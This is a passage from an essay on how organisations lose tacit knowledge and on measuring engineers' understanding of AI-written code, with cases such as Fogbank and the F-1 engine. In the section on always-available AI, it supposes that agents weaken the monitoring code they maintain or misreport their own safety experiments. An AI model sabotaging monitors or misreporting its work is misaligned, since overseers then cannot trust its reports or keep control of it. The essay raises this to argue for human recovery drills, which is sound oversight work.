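The cause was that the new Fogbank was too pure for the warhead. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, according to a 2009 article from Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The original purification had always left behind some of an impurity that a later step depended on, but nobody had ever written this down, tested for the impurity or controlled it. Once the new team understood its role, they added the right amount on purpose and monitored it.

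So in 2007 NNSA lacked some knowledge that nobody had ever had. The first makers had a process that worked, but they didn't know everything that made it work, so asking the retired experts might not have helped. An AI company is in much the same position from the first day if it adopts a training recipe because an agent found that it scored best.

NNSA and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disagree about how much of the trouble came from lost knowledge. In questions and answers reproduced in the Center's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having lost the recipe but conceded that retirements had made it harder to build a new production line. The Center thought that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. The timing gives this view some support, because the factory's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly.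 The year and the $69 million are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of lost knowledge. The impurity is better evidence, because it was missing from the records and better scheduling would not have changed that.

### An engine with twenty volumes of notes

The F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V Moon rocket, was far better documented. Its manufacturer, Rocketdyne, ran a programme to preserve what its staff knew. According to The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, this produced 20 volumes, along with taped interviews about hard-to-make parts and the tricks people had learned while making them. In 1992 Rocketdyne counted 248 current employees with F-1 experience and another 76 retirees who would be available. It estimated that restarting production would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, about 18% of the engine's $1.77 billion development cost. NNSA had also been confident about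 Fogbank, so this estimate could be too optimistic, and it remains untested because NASA never ordered any new engines.

Even 20 volumes may leave out a good deal, because the engineers found the design partly by trial and error. Robert Biggs, who worked on the F-1, describes its worst problem in NASA's *Remembering the Giants* (2023). In the second year of testing, combustion in the chamber became violently unstable 11 times, destroying the engine three times. The team tried 15 arrangements of baffles, the dividers that stick out from the plate where the propellants enter, and 14 designs of the plate itself, until "the instability went away". A drawing of the final plate doesn't show which features are essential, or how close the design is to one that blows up. An old company phone book listed 35 people who worked only on this kind of stability. By the last Moon landing, Rocketdyne's staff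 had fallen from 20,000 to 2,500.

In 2013 a team of young NASA engineers, born after the F-1 engine's last flight, studied it for ideas. They had drawings and data packages, but they also disassembled parts of two engines, as SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes. They scanned the gas generator, which drives the engine's pump, made some new parts with a laser-based printing method, and test-fired it. Modern instruments gave them data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. In NASA's *World’s Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion*, one of the managers explains that hands-on experience makes the agency's staff "smart buyers" of what industry offers.

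An engineer at the same NASA centre told KSL, a Utah news outlet, that nobody wanted simply to rebuild the F-1, so the episode doesn't settle whether the drawings would have been enough to do it. But it shows how much people can learn from a surviving machine without having met its makers. Software has an advantage here, because a program can survive as a perfect copy that anyone can run and take apart.

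### Why the loss stays hidden

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the general argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), before NNSA's trouble with Fogbank. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people hold in their skills and judgement but have not put into words, equations or diagrams. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to conclude that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them.

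Part of their evidence is how slowly the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but didn't test its own until August 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and still took more than five years from its decision in January 1947. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, which would have taken years however much they knew, so these delays are weaker evidence than they seem. Weapons designers' recollections are more direct evidence. The designers described using judgement to decide when to trust a computer simulation, and they had acquired that judgement by watching real tests prove simulations right or wrong.

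When experts leave an organisation, they take with them any skill that nobody recorded. Their documents remain, so checking the archive won't reveal the loss. Nothing fails at that point, because the warheads are already in the submarines and the engines have already flown. The gap appears only when someone tries to make or change the thing, which may be 10 or 20 years later. NNSA's staff had read the records, but they learned what was missing only after a batch failed.

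The delay may be even longer with software, because a program that is dead in Naur's sense can keep running for years before it needs a change or repair that the agent can't make.

### What existing drills find

Several professions rehearse recovery by staging small losses instead of waiting for a real one. The simplest drill is to restore a computer system from its backups. This tests more than counting the backups does, because a backup is useful only if someone can turn it into a working system. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted the company's main database. *Postmortem of Database Outage of January 31* explains that the regular backups had been failing silently. The backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the mail system had rejected the emails that reported the errors. GitLab recovered from a copy that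 an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier, and lost whatever users had changed since. Trying to restore a regular backup beforehand would have exposed the problem.

Other drills break something that works. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google engineers, describes an internal service called Chubby that was so dependable that other teams built programs which couldn't run without it. Google therefore switches Chubby off deliberately in any quarter when it has failed less than its target allows, and so discovers these dependencies soon after people create them. A company could switch off its coding agents for an afternoon, and would probably learn which jobs had come to depend on them. Switching off a service mostly tests programs, but the book also describes a role-playing exercise that tests people. An engineer has to diagnose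 a past or invented failure while a colleague reports what each step would reveal.

The best evidence on how skills fade under automation comes from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

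Sixteen pilots are few, and flying is a long way from programming. Still, the pattern suggests where to look. Engineers who have worked with agents for two years may write a correct loop as easily as ever and have lost track of how the parts of the system fit together. A drill that asked them to write a short function from memory would then miss the loss. (Nuclear plant operators, too, take simulator examinations, under a regulator's rules.)

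### Developers who would rather not work without AI

Unaided performance is becoming hard to measure. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up to its 2025 trial, again choosing at random which tasks developers could use AI for. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

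Both kinds of refusal distort the comparison. If developers withhold the tasks where AI would help most, the remaining tasks make AI look less useful than it is. METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the data too unreliable to say how large the benefit was.

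People who are unwilling to work without AI may still be able to. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which makes slower work without AI less attractive, and someone who can do a task by hand may find it tedious. But an organisation that relied on volunteers for its drills would face the same problem as METR, and would probably hear mostly from people who expected to do well. If it started the drills after everyone had stopped working unaided, it would also have nothing to compare later results with. These are reasons to make the drills part of the job and to hold the first ones early.

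### A drill for an AI research group

No AI company has published results from regular drills of this kind, so the following design is a proposal based on the cases above. Suppose a research group trains language models, and agents write most of its code and run many of its experiments.

1. **Draw the component and the people at random.** The list should include everything the group depends on, such as data filters, training code, test scripts and recent findings. Choosing by hand would favour the parts that people already know.
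2. **Withdraw the AI tools.** This means agents, chat assistants, code completion and search engines that answer with AI. People keep all existing code and notes, even those an AI wrote, because these would survive an outage. They work on a separate copy, so mistakes do no harm.
3. **Set one task with a known answer.** Staff either reproduce a result or find and fix a fault that a colleague has planted.
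4. **Fix a time limit and a series of hints.** A referee first points to the relevant document, then to the file, and finally explains the cause.
5. **Record time, correctness and the number of hints separately.** A team that succeeds in three hours after two hints has a different weakness from one that succeeds alone in two days.
6. **Give the same task to an able colleague from another group.** If the newcomer does equally well, the score reflects general skill and good notes more than knowledge of this system.

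In a reproduction task, staff might test an agent's finding that removing near-duplicate documents from the training data raises a small model's score on a mathematics test from 61 to 64. They would write the filter again from its description, train the model and compare scores. Because scores vary by chance between training runs, the referee first needs to run the agent's original code several times. If those runs score between 63 and 65, a score of 62 counts as a failure. If they don't reproduce the improvement, it may never have been real, and it would be unfair to blame staff for not reproducing it. A task like this would also have found the Fogbank impurity early, because a filter that follows the description but scores 61 shows that the description leaves out something important.

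For a repair task, a colleague could alter the training program so that, after a crash, it restarts the schedule that controls how strongly each batch of data changes the model. Training would continue without an error message, but the finished model would be slightly worse. Rerunning the training without a crash would produce a good model even if the person hadn't found the fault. The referee should therefore ask for the cause and check that the repaired program resumes the schedule correctly after another crash.

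One drill a month would detect only large changes in the success rate. If teams succeed in 9 out of 12 drills in a year, the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from about 43% to 95%, and a drop to 6 out of 12 the next year could easily be chance. The individual failures will often be more useful than the rate, because each one identifies a component that nobody can repair and usually a document that needs to be written. Finding these gaps only helps if someone acts on them. After Fogbank, GAO recommended that NNSA leave time in its schedules for unexpected technical problems, but it later closed the recommendation as not implemented and found the same problem in newer warhead programmes.

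### If AI will always be available

An engineer who fails such a drill might well object that it tests the wrong thing. A person who can't rebuild a system by hand may still be able to direct an agent to rebuild it in an hour. If the agent will always be available, the drill measures a skill the job no longer needs, and practicing that skill takes time away from better work.

This is right for most software on most days. Outages alone are a weak reply, since they usually last hours and a firm can wait or switch to another supplier's model. The billing firm would do better to withdraw only the agent that wrote the service and see whether its engineers can repair the service with a different agent. That test also covers a supplier withdrawing a model for good and leaving the firm with code suited to the way that model worked. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment faced a mild form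 of this problem when they had to extend their games with only the restricted chatbot.

Doubt about the AI itself is harder to resolve. Suppose an AI company suspects that its agents have been weakening the monitoring code they maintain, or have misreported experiments on their own safety. Asking the same agents to check would tell the company little, and another model might share the fault if it learned from similar data or from the first model's output. An older, trusted model could help, but it may not be capable enough to understand the newer one's work. The company needs some people who can repair the monitoring or rerun the experiments themselves, even slowly, and it can't train them after the suspicion arises.

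That argument applies to a small part of what agents build. It justifies drills without any AI help for monitoring systems, safety tests, access controls and the tools for shutting agents down, and perhaps for a sample of the research that major decisions rest on, but not making every engineer rebuild a billing page by hand each year. Even where the argument applies, passing the drill isn't enough, because people who can rebuild a monitor may still miss a subtle change that an agent makes to it the following week if they aren't checking for changes.

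## How can the understanding spread across a team be measured?

Engineers who can repair a training program in a drill may know nothing about the data filters, and this is normal. Storey (2026) notes in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that case studies from the 1980s found that no one developer understands all of a large system. A company therefore needs to know whether its staff together understand the whole system. Their average test score can't show this, because it is the same whether three engineers know the same half of the system or different halves.

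### Shared mental models and transactive memory

A *shared mental model* is the understanding of the work that team members have in common. *Transactive memory* is knowledge divided among the members, together with their awareness of who knows what. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) traces the idea of shared mental models to expert teams that could often coordinate without talking. Researchers used transactive memory to explain why people who had trained together outperformed those who had trained separately.

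The billing firm needs both. If Ana changes the card requests while Ben changes the ledger, they need to understand in the same way how the two fit together. But Ana doesn't have to know how the service recovers from a crash if Chloe does and Ana knows to ask her. Transactive memory can fail even when someone on the team has the knowledge, for example if Chloe understands crash recovery but everyone asks Ben about it.

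### Ratings, maps and questionnaires

Researchers often measure a shared mental model by having each team member rate how closely related each pair of concepts in the work is. A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network, dropping the direct link between two concepts if a chain of stronger links already connects them. The researchers then calculate how much the networks overlap. Other researchers use concept maps. In a 2006 study that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe, members placed concepts on a map to show what each teammate did, which tested whether they understood one another's roles.

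Researchers often measure transactive memory with questionnaires. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) defines the three dimensions covered by Lewis's 2003 questionnaire. *Specialisation* means that members have different expertise, *credibility* means that they trust one another's contributions, and *coordination* means that they can combine what they know smoothly. At the billing firm, engineers might rate statements such as "Each of us knows a different part of the service", "I trust what my colleagues tell me about their parts" and "We rarely do the same work twice".

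These are self-ratings, and people are poor judges even of their own understanding. The engineers could all agree that they know whom to ask and all be wrong about the person. To check, the firm could ask each engineer to name the colleague best able to repair each component, then test the people they named.

### A team that agrees and is wrong

Suppose the billing service has four components: price calculation, the ledger, card requests and crash recovery. Ana, Ben and Chloe rate from 1 to 5 how likely a change to one component is to break another. After a crash, the service checks the ledger to see who has already paid, but all three believe it queries the card company.

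| Pair | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Really linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and ledger | 5 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Ledger and card requests | 4 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Ledger and recovery | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Card requests and recovery | 5 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Prices and card requests | 2 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Prices and recovery | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

A simple way to turn the ratings into networks is to count every 4 or 5 as a link. The similarity of two networks is then:

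similarity = links in both networks / links in at least one of them

Ana and Ben have the same three links, so their similarity is 1. Chloe has those three and one more, so her similarity with each of them is 3/4, or 0.75. The team's average agreement is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83.

To measure accuracy, the firm compares each engineer's answers with the last column. Ana and Ben each score 2/4 and Chloe scores 2/5, so the average is 0.47. Everyone got two obvious links right, which kept the average from being lower. They all missed the link between the ledger and recovery, the one that prevents double charges.

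If Dana, whose network is entirely correct, replaced Chloe, accuracy would rise to 0.67 but agreement would fall to 0.67, so a firm that tracked only agreement would think the team had got worse.

Measuring accuracy requires a correct reference, and researchers usually use an expert's model. If nobody is an expert on the service, the engineers could build the reference by experimenting on a test copy, though they would find only the links that their experiments exercise. They should check the agent's summary before using it as the reference, because if all three engineers learned about recovery from the same mistaken summary, they would agree with one another and with the reference but still be wrong.

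### Does team knowledge go with better performance?

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. The correlation between team knowledge and performance was 0.38 after they corrected for unreliable measurement, so team knowledge accounted for about 14% of the differences in performance. They estimated that the correlation lies between 0.17 and 0.59 in 80% of settings. They also found that cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance, and that adding team knowledge raised this to 18.4%.

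The correlations depended on what the researchers measured:

| Measure of team knowledge | Teamwork behaviour | Performance | Objective performance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between members | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy against a reference | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Transactive memory | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Agreement did almost as well as accuracy, perhaps because members of these teams mostly agreed on things that were true. It would be risky to assume the same when team members agree about code that none of them wrote.

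The 0.62 correlation for transactive memory is probably inflated, because broad questionnaires include questions about coordination, which is itself a teamwork behaviour. Those questionnaires correlated with teamwork behaviour at 0.68, compared with 0.55 for measures that covered only specialisation. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017), an update by the same research group, also reversed part of the result. It found that shared mental models had the stronger link with performance, while transactive memory still had the stronger link with teamwork behaviour. The evidence therefore supports measuring both but gives little reason to prefer either.

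The link between team knowledge and good teamwork is a correlation. Teams that work well together talk more and so learn more about one another, which means good teamwork may produce team knowledge as well as result from it.

Shared mental models and transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance than average (0.52 and 0.54, respectively) in project teams, which include engineering teams and research groups. Simple rating scales of shared mental models predicted performance about as well as the more elaborate networks did (0.34 against 0.33), although the networks predicted teamwork behaviour better.

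### Cognitive debt in software teams

Effective software teams know where their expertise is, where the work needs it and how to apply it, according to a 2000 study by Faraj and Sproull cited in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026). On this view, a gap in one person's knowledge is a problem only when nobody else on the team can fill it.

The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey also treats cognitive debt as a team's loss of shared understanding. Her main example, in the blog post *cognitive debt* (Storey, 2026), is a group of students building a product in her entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

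One student team can't show how common this is, and Storey accepts that the code may have been messy too. She also lists warning signs: reluctance to change the system, changes with unexpected results, slow progress by newcomers, and losing track of who knows what. Most of these have other possible causes. For instance, messy code makes people reluctant to change it even when they understand it.

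Unexpected results are the easiest sign to turn into a measure. Before each change, an engineer would write down what they expect it to affect, and the team would later count how often these predictions were wrong. This is a prediction test built into ordinary work, though a team could improve its score by making only easy changes.

Written records can't take the place of such tests, because they go out of date too. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes an evening of AI-assisted work in which Storey made more than 20 changes to a tool she was building, which maps a system's design decisions. The next day, an AI check found that one of the changes contradicted a decision still on her own map. A new colleague who relied on the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

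### When people ask the AI first

Colleagues learn about each other when they ask questions. If Ana asks Chloe how recovery works, Ana gets an answer and learns that Chloe knows the subject, while Chloe learns that Ana is about to change something. According to transactive memory theory, teams keep their knowledge of who knows what up to date through many such exchanges. If Ana asks an agent instead, she may get an equally good answer, but she and Chloe learn nothing about each other.

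There are signs that people are turning to AI before their colleagues. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Employees now first asked Claude, its AI model, questions they had once asked colleagues, and one person said that junior staff came with questions less often. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly use AI in office work and found that they, too, often asked it before asking a person. The interviewees had learned what the AI was good at, but the AI recognised their expertise only temporarily, so it could not replace a colleague who remembers who knows what.

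Meske and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which AI advice made people more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each person. This can hurt a team even if every member improves, because members who have learned the same things from the same source will have the same gaps.

*When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 152 software professionals and found that those who were more discerning about which tasks to give to AI also consulted colleagues more often, though the link was fairly weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.25). Those who consulted colleagues more reported less fragmentation of knowledge in their teams. These findings don't contradict the reports from Anthropic, because the survey measured how thoughtfully people used AI, not how much, and everyone in it used AI for at least about half of their work. Answers to the three questions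 about consulting colleagues were also not very consistent with each other. Their reliability was 0.40, and researchers usually want 0.70, although a second measure of reliability was acceptable.

None of these studies tested what a whole team knew. Researchers who want to do so with existing questionnaires will have to reword statements like "I know where to get help" to be about getting help from people, because an engineer who takes every question to an agent can truthfully agree with the current wording.

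### Coverage

A more direct team measure is *coverage*, the share of a system's components that at least one person, or at least two, can explain when tested. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other sources, mostly by practitioners. One of these proposes a similar check, in which a team would list its most frequently changed files every quarter, see which of them AI wrote, and "test whether two engineers can explain each one".

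Suppose the billing firm tests its three engineers on all four components:

| Component | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Number who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| Ledger | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| Card requests | Fail | Pass | Pass | 2 |
| Recovery | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |

Each engineer passes half of the tests. One-person coverage is 100%, and two-person coverage is 50%. If all three had passed the tests on prices and card requests and failed the rest, the average score would be the same, but one-person coverage would be only 50%. The table also shows what the firm would lose if each engineer left. For example, if Chloe left, nobody could explain recovery. In this respect, coverage is similar to the truck factor, the smallest number of departures that would leave a project without enough knowledgeable staff, but coverage is based on test results.

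The test for each component could be any of the tasks used for individuals, such as predicting what happens after a crash or finding a planted fault. *We Can Measure How Fast We Ship* (leonids2005) proposes that whenever a team finishes a feature, an AI write a short quiz from the feature's development records and the members answer it independently. The questions would follow Naur's account of what programmers know, covering what the feature is for, why its design is justified and how to modify it.

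Larger teams can seem to have better coverage through luck alone. Suppose that someone who doesn't understand a component still has a 10% chance of passing its test. If none of the engineers tested understands the component, the chance that at least one passes is 27% (1 − 0.9³) with three engineers and 47% with six. Requiring two passes cuts the risk for six engineers to 11% if their lucky passes are independent, but they may not be if everyone has read the same summary. The firm should also test the same number of people on each component every time.

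Testing people on one component at a time can also miss whether they understand how components interact. Ana and Ben might each explain the ledger correctly without realising that recovery depends on it. Some of the tests should therefore cover links between components, starting with the links where a mistake would do the most harm.

Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies to use comprehension scores only at team level, because engineers who expect their managers to judge them by their scores may hide what they don't understand. The firm could report only the last column of the table, but someone would still need to know that Chloe can teach the others about recovery.

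### From small crews to large companies

Testing two people for half an hour on each of 40 components would take 40 hours of engineers' time, plus the time to write and check the questions. Relatedness ratings become impractical even sooner as the number of components grows. Four components make six pairs, but 100 components make 4,950, which is more than anyone will rate carefully.

The teams in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's analysis had about five members on average, and many of the methods come from work with military and other crews who do one job together. An AI company has hundreds or thousands of technical staff, who move between teams and work on systems that agents change every day. A single agreement score for all of them would mean little, since someone who maintains the data filters doesn't need to understand the billing service the way its engineers do. The company could instead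 calculate coverage within each team and set joint tasks for people from neighbouring teams. For example, an engineer from the training-data team and one from the model-training team could together predict what a change in the data format would break.

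## Do measurements of the code itself show how well people understand it?

A program can score every file in the billing service within seconds, much faster than testing the engineers. Popular programming tools already calculate such scores, and *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes studies that use them to approximate how easy AI-written code is to understand. The scores depend only on the text of the code, so they are useful for this purpose only if they match how well people understand the code when they read it.

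### Counting decisions

*Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. In simple cases it equals the number of decision points, such as loops and `if` statements, plus one. McCabe wanted to identify code that is hard to test or maintain.

The software company SonarSource introduced *cognitive complexity* in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. A decision at the top level adds 1 to the score, a decision nested inside another adds 2, and so on. Mixed sequences of "and" and "or" also add to the score.

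Here is a function that the billing service might run every night:

```python
def charge_customers(customers):
    for c in customers:
        if c.owes > 0:
            if not c.paid:
                write_pending(c)
                request_payment(c)
```

| Part of the function | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| `for c in customers` | 1 | 1 |
| `if c.owes > 0` | 1 | 2 |
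| `if not c.paid` | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure*. They show that if the three decisions came one after another instead of being nested, the cognitive complexity would drop to 3, but the cyclomatic complexity would still be 4.

Suppose someone swaps the last two lines. Both scores stay the same, as does any count of lines, words or symbols. But the service now requests the payment before writing the ledger entry, so it loses its protection against double charges.

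### Learning from readers' ratings

Another approach starts with people's opinions of the code. Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer had 121 students each rate the readability of the same 100 short pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. They then trained a model to use features of the code, such as line length and the number of names per line, to predict whether people would find it readable. Later researchers added features such as how well the comments match the code.

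These models predict what people think of code at a glance, and their predictions may not hold for other code. Chin and Holmes report that Posnett and colleagues reanalysed Buse and Weimer's ratings and found that the original model did not work well for code longer than seven lines. Posnett and colleagues predicted the ratings better using only the number of lines, the variety of symbols, and Halstead volume. Halstead volume is the total number of operators and operands (roughly, the symbols and names in the code) multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones.

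### 121 metrics and 63 readers

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough test of such scores. It used 50 Java methods (functions), each 30 to 70 lines long, from ten real projects. Fifty students and 13 professional developers studied up to eight methods each, and could look up related code and search the web. After studying each method, they clicked a button to say whether they had understood it. If they said yes, the method disappeared and they answered three questions about it, such as the purpose of another method it calls.

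The researchers compared the results with 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, readability scores, the quality of documentation and the reader's years of experience. They removed metrics that largely duplicated others, which left 73. None had a correlation stronger than 0.16 with any measure of understanding, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. For 51 of the 73, every correlation was weaker than 0.1.

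Metrics predict understanding better in combination. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, smaller version of the data with a statistical method that selects the most useful metrics. Given one case in which a reader understood a method and one in which a reader didn't, their model would rank the two correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They thought a useful score might be possible with more data. Scalabrino and colleagues reached 72% with the larger dataset, but their best model still misclassified a third of the cases. Their predictions of how many of the three questions someone would answer correctly were typically off by about one.

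Better inputs might improve predictions of how hard code is to understand, but adding one promising candidate, warnings from verifiers, did not improve them significantly. Verifiers are tools that try to prove that a program is free of certain errors, and they sometimes raise false alarms about correct code. Feldman and colleagues had found a small correlation (0.23) between the number of false alarms and how hard people found the code. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, added these warnings to six kinds of prediction model and tested them on Scalabrino and colleagues' data and on Buse and Weimer's.

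### Predicting time but not correctness

Cognitive complexity was not among the 121 metrics. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, calculated it for 427 pieces of code from ten earlier experiments and compared it with about 24,000 measurements of how well people had understood them.

| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Average correlation with cognitive complexity |
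|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.29 |
| Correctness | 6 | −0.13 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 0.00 |

People took longer over code with a higher complexity score, but they were hardly more likely to get it wrong. In some experiments they did better on the more complex code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers make up for difficult code by spending more time on it. This would be reassuring where engineers take that time, but it doesn't help identify engineers who read difficult code too quickly.

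The correlation with time looks much stronger than any Scalabrino and colleagues found, partly because Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged all readers' results for each piece of code, which removes most of the differences between people. Scalabrino and colleagues kept each reader's result separate. A score can therefore give a fair idea of how long code will take readers on average and still be nearly useless for judging whether a particular reader understands it.

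Lavazza and colleagues used the same ten experiments to check whether cognitive complexity predicts people's results better than older measures, and found that it did not. In 20 of 29 comparisons it did about as well as a simple count of lines, and in the other nine the line count was the better predictor slightly more often.

Differences between readers can hide any effect the code has on understanding. In *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues had seven undergraduates repair faults in 28 Java methods and found no correlation between measurements of the code and repair times. An earlier experiment with the same methods had found a relationship, but it had only three participants, all with similar skills. Both experiments were very small, but Scalabrino and colleagues also found that results varied slightly more between readers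 of the same method than between methods read by the same person.

### Are most scores just measuring length?

A line count may do so well because the other scores correlate strongly with it. Chin and Holmes analysed 604,000 methods and functions from large open-source projects in five programming languages. They report that length accounts for 91% of the variation in number of characters, 83% in Halstead volume and 71% in cyclomatic complexity.

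Some scores include length explicitly. The maintainability index, which many tools report, has this common form:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(Halstead volume) − 0.23 (cyclomatic complexity) − 16.2 ln(lines of code)

Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 11.2 points (16.2 × ln 2), before counting the increase in volume. Each extra decision lowers it by 0.23 through the complexity term, so doubling the length lowers the index as much as adding 49 decisions.

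Length may also help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Researchers usually pick code of similar length, which removes much of the variation they want to study, and they show each person at most about 16 pieces. The average Java method in Chin and Holmes's data has 450 characters, but they calculated that the average for 16 methods chosen at random could easily be anywhere from about 180 to 720.

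Anyone who proposes a new score should therefore show that it predicts people's results better than a line count does. It remains unproven that length itself makes code hard to understand, since Chin and Holmes tested no readers and earlier experiments on the effect of length had mixed results.

### Readable, understandable and understood

Code is *readable* if it is easy to read, *understandable* if a suitable person could understand it with reasonable effort, and *understood* if someone has understood it. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four lines that fetch a web page's cookies and attach them to a request. The code would score well on readability models because its lines are short and its names are clear, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell what happens if there are no cookies.

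The researchers also interviewed five developers about the method that had been hardest to understand in their experiment. Four stopped after about five minutes without understanding it, yet two of the five called it understandable. One of those two had not understood it, and explained that he would need more time because he didn't know the system. He may well have been right that the code was understandable.

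People also confuse these properties when they judge themselves. In the version of the data that De Silva and colleagues used, readers said they had understood the method in 304 of 440 cases. In 89 of those 304 (29%), they then answered at most one of the three questions correctly.

No score calculated from code alone can show that anyone understands it. Suppose two firms run identical copies of a billing service. Engineers at one firm have studied the code for months, while those at the other accepted it from an agent without reading it. Any score calculated from the code would be the same for both firms.

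A good score is weaker evidence that someone understands the code now that an agent can write simple code that nobody reads. It was better evidence when people wrote and reviewed the code. Chin and Holmes rely on that human involvement when they argue, in their own study, that code in a well-run project must have been comprehensible to somebody because developers wrote it, reviewed it and kept changing it.

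Some researchers measure the reader instead of the code. *NRevisit* (2025) proposes counting how often a programmer's eyes return to each region of the code, and reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between this count and mental load measured by EEG. Unlike a code metric, this count differs from person to person, but like other physiological measures it tracks effort rather than understanding.

### How AI-written code scores

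*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared functions that people had written in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from each function's description. Across 787,562 pairs, the AI versions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity. An earlier comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that Java functions written by people averaged 13.4 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 3.5, while those written by three AI models averaged 6.1 to 8.4 lines and a complexity of 1.8 to 2.4.

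By these scores, the AI code is much easier to understand. But Improta and colleagues warn that such compressed code can leave out error handling and unusual cases. A version of `charge_customers` that did nothing about declined cards would score better than one that handled them, because leaving out that work would make it shorter and simpler. The AI models also saw only a description, which may not have mentioned special cases that the original programmers had learned about.

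The difference may mostly disappear in real projects. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code that AI probably wrote with similar code by people and finds only small differences in structure. Programmers may have extended or corrected the AI's code before adding it, or given the AI more information than a short description.

Readability models have a further problem with AI-written code, because researchers trained them on code written by people. De Silva and colleagues cite a study by Sergeyuk and colleagues in which scores from several of these models poorly matched people's judgements of AI-written Java.

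### When an AI tries to write readable code

Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, studied 403 changes by AI agents that were meant to make Python code more readable. They found these changes by searching the agents' descriptions of their work for words like "readability" and "clarity". The maintainability index got worse in 56% of the changes, and the code got longer in 72%. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 43% and fell in 10%.

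The agents may have made the code harder to read, or the scores may be poor measures of readability. Some of the changes also included unrelated work. Chin and Holmes describe a similar result from a study of human programmers, in which four readability models did not detect the improvements that developers said they had made. An agent that adds a helpful comment or names an intermediate result makes the code longer, which may lower the index even though readers benefit. Only a test with readers could show which explanation is right.

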